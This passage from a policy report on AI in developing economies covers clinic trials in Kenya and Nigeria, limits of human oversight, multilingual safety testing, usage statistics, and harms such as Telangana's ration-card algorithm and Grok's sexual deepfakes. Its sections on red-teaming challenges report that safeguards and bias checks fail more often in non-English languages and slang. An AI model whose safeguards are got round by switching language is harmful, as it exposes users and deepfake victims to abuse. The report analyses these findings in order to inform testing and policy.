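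### Medical advice in Nairobi and Kano

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads an officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it detects no problem, a yellow mark if it has advice the officer can choose to open, and a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

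*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers who were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 of the visits and found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

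Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, made patients' health the main outcome of a trial at Penda with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the rest. However, patients were unevenly spread, and at one clinic officers with the tool saw 90 of the patients in the analysis while those without it saw 585. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data were consistent with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

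They concluded that any benefit was probably modest. Their best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda handles about 1,000 visits a day. If all of them resembled those in the trial, delaying the tool by a year would lead to around 1,800 more treatment failures on the best estimate, but it could lead to as many as 4,700 or prevent a few hundred. The argument against delay is therefore weaker here than in schools. The tool was cheap to run, at about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. The four cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

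An average over thousands of cases of coughs and fevers can also obscure a benefit to a few people. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool's prompt, she would have sent home a child with a serious condition. A handful of such cases would matter a great deal to the families but barely change the failure rate.

The officers with AI Consult wrote better notes in both studies, and expert readers more often approved of their diagnoses and treatment plans. Research in Nigeria gives reason to doubt that such results settle whether care improved. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 21 health workers and 660 patients at two clinics in Kano. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then received comments from a language model and could revise the plan. A doctor examined the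 same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The doctor then rated both versions of the plan without being told which one the AI had influenced.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI improved care in 95% of cases. The doctors saw little or no improvement. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%, while tests of no clinical use became more common. The AI led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

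For 59 patients, Abaluck and colleagues also asked more highly trained doctors to judge the plans from the written records alone. These doctors found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower with AI, while the doctors who had met the same patients found a difference of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The more highly trained doctors may have been right, because much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose future risks they may judge more accurately. But the doctors on site may have known which patients would keep up an aggressive treatment. Either way, improvements in written notes are weaker evidence than they seem. So is praise from users, such as the officers who answered Penda's survey, all of whom said that AI Consult had improved their care.

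### What the people in charge could catch

The table sets each result beside the human checks on the AI.

| Trial | Who checked the AI's output | Average result | Who gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice, Kenya (Otis and colleagues) | The business owner, alone | No clear effect | Weaker firms lost nearly 10%; stronger ones may have gained 15% |
| English, Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) | Teachers with three days' training, who supplied the first prompt and walked round the room | +0.31 standard deviations | Stronger and better-off students gained most |
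| Maths, Sierra Leone (Google) | Teachers who planned the lesson, led the discussion and summed up | +0.26 standard deviations | Stronger students gained most |
| Clinics, Nairobi (Agweyu and colleagues) | Clinical officers, who made every decision | Better notes; no clear change in treatment failure | No clear difference between groups of patients |
| Clinics, Kano (Abaluck and colleagues) | Health workers, with a doctor treating every patient | Little or no improvement, according to doctors on site | Perhaps a few patients at risk of serious errors |

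The only trial in which people were clearly worse off was also the only one in which they used the AI without supervision. None of the researchers varied the amount of supervision, so this does not prove that supervision made the difference. Running a business is also a vaguer task than learning fractions, and bad suggestions about it are harder to recognise.

Penda's first study provides the best evidence that supporting staff matters. In the opening month, officers who could see the tool's red warnings left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than officers who could not. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. Officers then resolved more of the problems, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Before the study, Penda had audited 100 cases from an earlier version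 of the tool and found no harmful advice. During the study, it reviewed any case in which a patient came to harm.

A person in charge is not always an effective check. The health workers in Kano knew that the AI could be wrong and had been told to accept only advice they agreed with. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were hardly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In Nairobi, experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red warnings and judged about 92% of the AI's advice to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. They considered the officer's decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Most of those officers probably ignored good advice rather than accepted bad advice.

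Some laws rely on human oversight. South Korea's science ministry, for example, does not count a system as high-impact if a person takes part in the final decision. The Kano results suggest that this is a poor reason for an exemption unless the person has information the system lacks or can recognise its mistakes. A teacher who planned the lesson usually meets that condition, but a junior health worker who consults an AI because no doctor is available may not meet it.

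### From a trial to a national programme

Governments have to make decisions for whole countries, where conditions differ from those in a trial. De Simone and colleagues chose schools that had computer labs, and even these had power cuts and internet outages. Monitors visited the sessions, and teachers had a group chat and people to contact when something went wrong. A ministry that installed the same chatbot in thousands of schools without this help might get a much smaller effect. In a study of 637 students in Ghana, those who used an AI maths tutor called Rori improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test over eight months, compared with 2.12 for the others. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a much larger trial to see whether such gains hold up in different schools.

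Scale can also change the effect. A car wash that gets good advice may win customers from the one across the road, but if both get it, neither may gain. A few hundred owners spread across Kenya rarely compete with each other, so a trial of that size would not detect this.

Rare serious harms are even harder to detect. Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, but the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,600. At that rate, a trial of this size would have roughly a 5% chance of finding no cases. In a country with 10 million clinic visits a year, the same rate would mean more than 6,000 people harmed annually. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take over 100,000 patients. They also warn that clinicians who depend on such tools for years may lose skills, which a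 14-day follow-up could not reveal.

If every clinic in a country uses the same model, a faulty update could affect all of them at once. In the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced one version of Gemini with another after six weeks, as it would for any customer. A ministry that approves a system based on a trial will usually be running a different version a year later, so it needs a way to detect changes in results.

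### Safeguards in other languages

These trials also provide little evidence about languages other than English. The Benin City programme taught English, and schools in Sierra Leone teach in English. Students there might do worse with a tutor that had to explain fractions in Temne, a major language of the district where the trial took place. Safeguards, like accuracy, may be weaker in less widely used languages, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mostly with examples in widely used ones.

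The network of AI safety institutes has run joint tests in several languages. Korea AISI, South Korea's member of the network, lists a first exercise in November 2024 that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on maths, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The institutes found that such testing was feasible but that they needed to agree on their methods. Until they do, differences in scores between languages may partly reflect differences in how each institute ran the tests.

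The second exercise tested safeguards. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Kenya was among the other participants, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy. How well the safeguards worked varied with the language and the type of harm. Both models are now old, so the existence of these differences matters more than their size.

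The exercise also exposed problems with the tests. Korea AISI's summary mentions imperfect translation, the subjectivity of grading and the limits of automated scoring. The last is a particular problem because the grader is usually another language model. If it performs poorly in Telugu, it may miss the same failures as the model it is grading. People who speak the language have to check the scores, and they are hard to find for languages in which few AI researchers work.

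The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from the technology and media regulator IMDA, describes a challenge in late 2024 in which people looked for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to Campaign Asia, 54 specialists in language and culture from nine countries took part in person and more than 300 people joined online. Nearly 70% of the biased answers they found were in regional languages rather than English, and 86.1% of them took only a single prompt. This suggests that ordinary users could come across such answers without trying to.

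The 70% figure is the share of biased answers that came from prompts in regional languages, not the rate at which those prompts produced biased answers. If the participants wrote 70% of their prompts in regional languages, the models were no more likely to give biased answers in those languages. If they wrote half of their prompts in regional languages, the models gave biased answers more than twice as often in those languages. A useful comparison would need the number of prompts in each language as well as the number of biased answers.

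A second challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), brought together more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries to test whether AI applications would leak private data. Officials involved told GovInsider that safeguards that seem robust in English can fail when users switch to another language or regional slang.

Less is known about the most serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, notes that the same answer can be fairly harmless in one country and dangerous in another, and calls for more research on how cultural blind spots affect these threats.

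Safety and inclusiveness largely coincide here. If a safeguard stopped 99% of harmful requests in English and 90% in Telugu, it would fail ten times as often in Telugu. If nine-tenths of the test prompts were in English and the rest in Telugu, the developer could truthfully report that it stops about 98% overall. That average would hide the weaker protection in Telugu, much as the average in Kenya hid the losses of weaker firms. Fixing the weakness would also protect English speakers, because someone who finds it can use it to harm people anywhere.

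Safety and inclusiveness can still conflict, depending on how a developer responds to weak safeguards. A company that finds its safeguards weak in Telugu could improve them, or it could block Telugu, which would make the product safer but less inclusive. Requiring full testing in every language before release would encourage companies to block languages, especially those with few paying users. Holding companies to their New Delhi pledge on language testing and asking them to fix the worst gaps first would put less pressure on them to do so.

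These tests do not have to be large. If a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests in one language and 90% in another, a test with about 100 prompts in each language would detect the difference about four times out of five. Detecting a difference between 99% and 98% as reliably would take about 2,300 prompts in each. A health ministry with a few Hausa-speaking nurses could therefore find a medical chatbot's worst failures within days, before any patients used it.

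## Measurements of who uses AI and who can build it

Trials and language tests can show a ministry whether an AI tool works for the people who have it, but not how many people have it or what stops the rest. Most figures on those questions come from AI companies, and even for the United States, two credible measurements differ by a factor of almost two.

### Counting users

The widest count of AI use, in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), covers 147 economies. It includes everyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft bases the count on anonymous data from its own platforms rather than a survey, and adjusts the data for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population.

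In the second quarter of 2026, the rate of AI use was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4% in Thailand, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%. Income does not fully explain the order, since South Africa's rate in the first quarter was 23.1%, slightly ahead of Japan's 22.5% (IT-Online, 2026).

Microsoft's estimates of AI use count a person who tries a chatbot once the same as one who works with it all day. Microsoft requires a minimum amount of activity, but Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this applies to everything Microsoft tracks, not to time spent on AI. Where Microsoft has too little data, it gives a country its region's average, which is why several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical figures. A government in one of these countries could double AI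 use with almost no change in the published rate. Our World in Data adds that the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are also less certain, so Iran's place among the fastest-growing users deserves some doubt.

Surveys produce much higher estimates. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026. That is 28 percentage points above Microsoft's estimate for the previous quarter, a difference more than twice as large as the gap Microsoft reports between the Global North and South. Survey respondents may misremember or exaggerate their use, and Microsoft may miss use on phones. Any such undercount could be worst in poorer countries, where a phone is often a person's only computer. Microsoft's data are therefore safer to use for trends than for levels of adoption, and small differences in countries' ranks mean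 little.

The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* relies on web traffic to chatbot sites, which can miss people who use an app. Stanford University's yearly AI Index takes most of its figures on use from other organisations, so it shares the weaknesses of those figures.

### A usage index for two countries

Anthropic measures how much people use its chatbot, Claude, rather than how many people use it. To compare countries of different sizes, it divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In the resulting index, a value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

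*Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports that the United States accounts for 21.6% of Claude use and India for 7.2%. India's index, which is its share of use divided by its share of working-age people, is 0.27. This implies that India has about 27% of the working-age people in the comparison. Its share of the world's working-age people is closer to 19%, but the comparison excludes China and some other countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, which raises the share of every country included. The United States has about 6% of the working-age people in the comparison.

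- United States: 21.6 ÷ 6 = 3.6
- India: 7.2 ÷ 27 = 0.27

India has the second-highest total Claude use of any country, but the average working-age American uses Claude about 13 times as much as the average Indian. Brazil and South Korea each account for 3.7% of total use. Because Brazil has about four times as many working-age people, its index, which measures use relative to working-age population, is a quarter of South Korea's. Nigeria's index is 0.2.

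Dividing a country's rate in Microsoft's data by the world rate of 18.8% gives a similar index. The United States then gets 1.8, half its figure for Claude, and Thailand gets 0.7. The indexes differ partly because Microsoft's counts people while Anthropic's counts use, which gives heavy users more weight. Anthropic's index also covers only Claude, so a country that prefers a rival's chatbot will appear to use little AI.

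Both measures probably miss some of the use that matters most in poor countries. The Kenyan business owners in the trial by Otis and colleagues used GPT-4 through WhatsApp. A farmer who calls an AI advice line doesn't visit a chatbot's website, and may not own a device that Microsoft's data cover.

### Where people drop out

To use AI, a person needs electricity, then an internet connection, then the skill to use that connection. Microsoft publishes averages for all three. The last two columns of the table divide each figure by the one above it, which gives the share of people at one step who reach the next.

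| Step | Global North, % of people | Global South, % of people | North, % of previous step | South, % of previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 | 98 | 89 |
| Internet | 90.1 | 65.7 | 92 | 74 |
| Digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 | 78 | 73 |
| AI use, early 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 39 | 32 |

The Global South falls furthest behind at the second and last steps. If it had the North's electricity, internet access and skills, but the share of its skilled people who use AI stayed at 32%, its rate of AI use would be 70.1% × 0.32, or about 22.4%. That would close just under 60% of the gap. The estimate is rough because the data come from different years and age groups, but it suggests that building power lines and phone masts would leave much of the gap in place.

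The averages also combine countries with different problems. In the poorest countries, most people don't use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that tracks connectivity, estimated in November 2025 that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. According to the World Bank, some 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa are offline.

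Many people who live within range of a network cannot afford to use it. The United Nations' target is for a basic data plan to cost no more than 2% of average monthly income. In unequal countries, using the average makes data look more affordable than it is for poorer people. If a plan costs 2% of the average income, someone who earns a quarter of the average would pay 8% of their income for it, and would still need a phone.

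South Asia has more people online, but the World Bank finds that unreliable electricity, slow broadband and weak adult literacy hold AI back there. About 23% of formal firms in India report using AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and the difference is larger for advanced uses. The Indian figure excludes informal businesses, where most Indians work.

About nine in ten Thais are online, and they feel unusually positive about AI, according to an earlier edition of the AI Index cited by Microsoft. Yet only about one in seven uses AI. Language is a plausible reason. Japan's rate of use was low for a rich country until models improved in Japanese. On one test of general knowledge, the accuracy of OpenAI's models in Japanese rose from 50% to 80% between March 2023 and August 2024, and the gap with their English scores shrank from 20 points to 9. Use in Japan later grew by a third in under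 a year. Microsoft acknowledges that national policies took effect over the same period, so the growth can't all be attributed to language.

The multilingual test that Microsoft uses to show progress in Asia covers 14 languages besides English. It includes Swahili and Yoruba but not Thai, Lao or Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, so better scores are not evidence of progress in those three. Languages like these most need the open data that Current AI is meant to pay for.

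Price can keep even people with internet access and the necessary skills from using AI. A subscription of $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is at least about a fifth of average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income. Free versions usually have usage limits.

### Who can build it

AI use and AI development are both very unequal, but in different ways. The United States ranks 21st in use, but Stanford's 2025 index counted 40 notable AI models from American organisations in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe.

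The usage index can also be calculated for compute. The World Bank puts Sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's people at 18% and its share of data-centre capacity at 0.6%, which gives an index of 0.03. Nigeria's index for Claude use is six times as high. Only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI, so the shortage of suitable compute is probably worse than the index indicates. The World Bank's regional group for the Middle East includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the world's top 25 for AI development and computing capacity, as well as Afghanistan and Pakistan, which have nothing comparable.

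How much this matters depends on what a country wants to build. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre and the money to fill it with chips. Adapting an existing model to local crops or court procedures takes far less, and writing an application on top of one may take only a few programmers and a cloud account. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) quotes Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, as saying that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. He is referring to adapting models and writing applications. India subsidises chips on the premise that some countries should be more ambitious.

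Local data centres are a poor first purchase for a country whose clinics lack reliable power. A ministry can rent computing capacity abroad, although it will pay in foreign currency and its records may become subject to another country's law.

### Will the gap grow?

In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund tried to estimate how these differences will affect incomes. They assumed that a country's gain from AI depends on how much of its economy consists of work AI can affect, how prepared it is to use AI, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Rich countries generally do better on all three. In their model, AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Improving preparedness and access narrowed the difference but was unlikely to remove it.

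The first assumption is the most open to question. A measure of exposure is based on the jobs people have now, so an economy with many farmers and few accountants will score low. But in a district with no specialist doctors or private tutors, AI might supply a service that nobody provides now. The tutoring trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone suggest such gains are possible, and a model built on existing jobs would tend to understate them.

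The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025), which is mainly about Asia and the Pacific, warns that if governments do little, AI could reverse poorer countries' long period of catching up, because countries start with such different infrastructure, skills and institutions. Its title alludes to the way industrialisation pulled some economies far ahead of others. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* makes a similar comparison with electricity and the combustion engine.

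Poor countries can gain from AI even as their incomes diverge from those of rich countries. If AI raises average income from $50,000 to $55,000 in one country and from $1,000 to $1,040 in another, the second country is better off but further behind. Someone who cares mainly about poverty will judge that outcome differently from someone who cares about bargaining power between states.

Optimists argue that AI can spread cheaply. Anyone can download an open model, one whose trained parameters have been published, and a phone network can carry advice to people without laptops. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) favours "small AI", low-cost tools for particular tasks that work through text messages, basic phones and voice calls, which also help people who cannot read. The bank's press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) even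 says that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

That claim depends heavily on governments acting quickly to close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions, which are much the same gaps that the pessimists expect to persist. *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the World Bank itself expects more inequality and more concentrated market power if governments fail to act. The two camps therefore disagree less about the technology than about how well governments will perform, and the record of earlier promises to connect everyone is not encouraging.

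Usage data cannot yet show whether poorer countries are diverging from rich ones or following the same path a few years late. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, and the North's rate rose from 1.75 to 1.78 times the South's. But a delay would also widen the gap at first, and the gap would close only once use in rich countries levelled off. If the ratio kept rising after that, it would be much stronger evidence of divergence.

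### Depending on a few suppliers

Low use of AI and dependence on foreign suppliers are separate problems, though they often appear together in lists of what poorer countries lack. A country where hardly anyone uses AI has little to lose if a supplier leaves. As its adoption policy succeeds, a price rise, a cyberattack or a foreign government's order can hurt it more. When Anthropic suspended its Fable model in June 2026 because of American export controls, the countries with the most users had the most to lose.

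Dependence on an underlying AI model is easy to overlook. If a health ministry buys a triage tool, a translation service and a records assistant from three local firms, and all three products send their queries to the same American model, that model's developer could stop them all with one decision. Rich institutions also depend on such models. The World Bank team that wrote the *World Development Report* tidied its drafts with an internal tool that used ChatGPT 5 and Copilot, but the World Bank could easily pay for a replacement.

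The World Bank advises countries to make sure their national systems work with several platforms and providers. A small country that splits its purchases may lose a discount, however, and it has to test each model in its own languages. It can limit these costs by keeping its records and test questions in a format any supplier's system can read, and by asking bidders which model their product uses. Neighbouring countries could also buy together, which would give them more bargaining power.

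Open models partly protect a ministry from losing access to AI, since the developer cannot take back a copy the ministry has downloaded. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that people in Africa used the free chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, two to four times as much as people in other regions. But most of them use DeepSeek's own service and can lose access just as ChatGPT users can. A ministry that runs its own copy still needs chips, which come from a handful of foreign manufacturers, and staff who can keep the system secure.

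The usage counts don't measure any of this. Microsoft's rate is the same whether a country relies on one supplier or uses ten.

### Use without benefit

The rates also don't measure whether AI benefits people. A pupil who uses it to copy an essay and a nurse who uses it to catch a wrong dose each count as one user. In the Kenyan trial, the owners who lost money by following a chatbot's advice would have raised the country's adoption rate.

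Widespread use can still have modest effects. The Harvard survey found that 60.8% of working-age Americans used generative AI, but workers estimated that they spent only 5.3% of their work hours using it and that it saved them 2.1% of their total hours. The time saved does not show whether the work got better or worse.

Anthropic (2026) has tried to measure benefit more directly by having Claude answer questions about anonymous transcripts, recording how complex people's tasks are and how often Claude succeeds at them. Claude is evaluating its own work, which is an obvious problem. The transcripts also end when the conversations do, so they don't show whether the crop survived or the patient recovered. In Kano, too, the AI's help looked better in written records than it did to the doctors who had met the patients.

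National averages also don't show who is left out. A rate of 15% could mean that about one person in seven uses AI in every village, or that most office workers in the capital use it and almost nobody else does. Household surveys that already cover income, schooling and phones could distinguish these cases by adding three questions: whether anyone used AI in the past month, what for, and what happened when they followed its advice.

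## Recorded harms in developing economies

Usage counts also leave out people who never chose to use AI but whose government used it to make decisions about them. Evidence of AI harm, to them or anyone else, comes mostly from journalists, courts and regulators, one case at a time. A well-documented case can prove that a harm happened and how, but it can't show how common the harm is and rarely shows whether people would have fared better under the procedure the AI replaced.

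### Ration cards in Telangana

India promises subsidised grain to about two-thirds of its people. In the southern state of Telangana, a family needs a ration card to buy it, and a family that owns a car does not qualify. Since 2016 the state has checked claims with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The company Posidex developed the system, and the Hyderabad police were the first to use it.

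The databases have no reliable common identifier, so the system has to estimate which records belong to the same person. In this technique, which Amnesty International (2024) describes and which is known as entity resolution, software first cleans the records and discards pairs that clearly do not match. It then scores the remaining pairs by how similar their names, addresses and dates of birth are, and groups those that probably refer to one person. Requiring an exact match would fail because clerks spell the same name in different ways. But a system that tolerates different spellings will sometimes merge the records of two people with similar names.

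An algorithm used by the Indian state of Telangana wrongly matched the husband of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, with a car owner, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). Her husband was a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, and the car owner was Syed Hyder Ali. The state had cancelled the family's card for subsidised food in 2016, and in 2021, when her husband had cancer, it refused to renew the card because of the car. With help from a charity, Bee traced the real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but then told her, wrongly, that her family earned too much. In January 2024 she still had no card. Rice costs 1 rupee a kilogram with a card and about 40 on the market.

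Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 without telling the families. They found out when ration shops turned them away, according to a petition described in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown*. The activist S Q Masood took his petition to the Supreme Court of India, which ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022). The judges did not mention an algorithm in the order, though Masood's lawyer had blamed one at the hearing, as The News Minute's *Should be cautious* reports. He also blamed wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers, India's biometric identity numbers, and some of the cancellations predate the algorithmic system, Samagra Vedika, so it is unclear how many the system caused.

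By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-checking and processed 205,734, of which it approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The error rate for all 1.9 million cancelled cards may be lower, because families who believed they qualified were more likely to apply, or higher, because some eligible families will have moved away or given up. The total number of wrongful cancellations would be 15,471 if the state had wronged only the families it approved, and about 143,000 if the 7.5% rate held for every cancelled card.

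The state government had said that the system linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. Even a 5% error rate could harm many families. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 families own cars, and the system finds 90% of them but also assigns a car to 5% of the other 95,000. It would flag 4,500 families correctly and 4,750 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged families would have no car.

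Officials were supposed to catch such mistakes by verifying claims in person, but Bee says nobody ever visited her home. They could also overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, though agreeing with it took less work. As written, these procedures are the kind of human oversight that exempts a system from South Korea's high-impact rules.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, replied that the old in-person checks had been opaque and corrupt, and that departments had found the new system very accurate. His first point has some merit, since an official who wants a bribe can also deny a widow her rice. Without an error rate for the old procedure, nobody can tell whether the algorithm made wrongful exclusion more common. But the algorithm seems to have made refusals harder to challenge. Masood says that people used to get answers from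 local officials, who now often don't know the reason themselves.

Outsiders could not check the accuracy claims. The state would not release the source code, saying Posidex had rights over it, and Amnesty International could not complete an audit because it had no access to the software. David Nolan, an Amnesty researcher, thinks governments also have an incentive to flag more people as ineligible, including some who are eligible, because they have to show that such systems save money.

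A parliamentary committee noted in July 2026 that India had removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025 and said this had improved targeting, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (2026). That total does not show how many cards were removed by mistake. The Reporters' Collective's *AI series* found that thousands of living people in the state of Haryana lost their pensions after a family database wrongly listed them as dead.

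The most useful guardrail Telangana lacked was a simple rule to send each family a notice with the reason for cutting it off and keep supplying grain until someone had visited. This would have let some ineligible families collect cheap rice for a few more months, a much smaller harm than cutting off a family that depends on it. In January 2024 the state was using the same system to issue new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

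### Sexual deepfakes in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia's communications regulator, quoted by DW, said these included images of women and minors. The images circulated on X, so this abuse came to light much faster than the cancellations in Telangana.

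The regulator sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January, asking for technical safeguards. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reports that X's replies relied mainly on users to report bad images, which the regulator found insufficient. It had good reason, since an image can be reported only after somebody has seen it, and a woman may never learn that a stranger has made one of her. A safeguard that refuses the request protects her even if she never learns of it.

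On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers while it worked on the safeguards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (2026). Charging for the tool reduces the number of abusers and makes them easier to trace, but it doesn't stop those who pay. Indonesia blocked Grok two days later, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that they were the first countries to block it. Malaysia also announced legal action against both companies.

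Both governments later restored access. Indonesia did so after the company promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for responding to incidents. Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* cites an official who said the ministry would keep checking these measures and could reimpose the ban. Malaysia lifted its restriction after X confirmed at a meeting that it had put the necessary measures in place, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*. A company's own confirmation is weak evidence that a safeguard works. Regulators could have asked for test results as a condition of reopening, including results for prompts in Malay and Indonesian.

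The episode suggests that a government can act quickly without a special AI law, since Malaysia relied on its existing communications act. It is unclear how much the blocks achieved, because xAI had already started to restrict the tool and regulators from Europe to Asia were also putting pressure on the company. The blocks also stopped people from using Grok for lawful purposes, as Italy's block did with ChatGPT, and they could not remove images that people had already saved. Indonesia's population of about 280 million gives a company a strong reason to negotiate, but a small, poor country that blocked the same product might not get a reply.

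People could make fake sexual images with ordinary editing software long before Grok existed, but with AI they no longer need skill or much time. Such abuse has therefore very plausibly become more common, though the number of victims in either country is hard to establish because many don't know the images exist and others will not want to tell the police.

### Fake endorsements in India's 2024 election

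During India's 2024 general election, fake videos spread that appeared to show the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Representatives of both men disowned the videos, and police opened investigations. The actors temporarily lost control of their political reputations, and some voters presumably believed the videos. There is no good evidence that the videos changed the result, and their effect would be very difficult to isolate from everything else voters heard during the campaign.

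Unlike two of the most famous people in India, a candidate for a village council cannot get a denial into every newspaper within a day, and a fake released the night before a vote may influence voters before anyone answers it. In such cases, voters and local journalists need a way to check a recording themselves. WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024) contrasts their position with a case in the United States, where WIRED reporters used a non-profit's detection tool to confirm that pictures of Taylor Swift fans supporting Donald Trump were probably fake.

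A detector trained mostly on clear English recordings, real and fake, may perform badly on a Telugu speech that was filmed with a cheap phone and forwarded in compressed form by hundreds of people. It can miss a fake that misleads voters, or wrongly flag a genuine recording of a bribe and so let a politician dismiss it.

India had no general duty to label synthetic video in 2024. The rules it introduced in February 2026 create one, but people who want to deceive voters will try to remove the labels, so the rules still depend on detection. They also don't address older methods, such as presenting footage of a riot from another year as today's news, which an AI detector won't flag because the footage isn't AI-generated.

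### Content moderation and data work in Kenya

AI can also harm the people who help to make it. Workers in Nairobi review disturbing posts for social networks and label examples used to train AI systems. Sama, a contractor there, has provided both services. In January 2023, TIME reported that Sama had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label passages about violence and sexual abuse, which OpenAI used to build a filter for ChatGPT. The filter made the chatbot safer for its users, but building it exposed the workers to harm.

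The main court cases concern Sama's other business, moderating Facebook for its owner, Meta. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, brought one case, and a group of more than 180 moderators brought the other. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the moderators accuse Meta and its partners of trafficking them, sacking them unfairly, obstructing their union, invading their privacy and giving them poor working conditions. The group says that Sama dismissed its members for trying to organise a union, and that they could not then get the same jobs at Majorel, the firm that took over the contract (MyJoyOnline). They have also complained of a lack of mental health support. The group sought $1.6 billion in compensation, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

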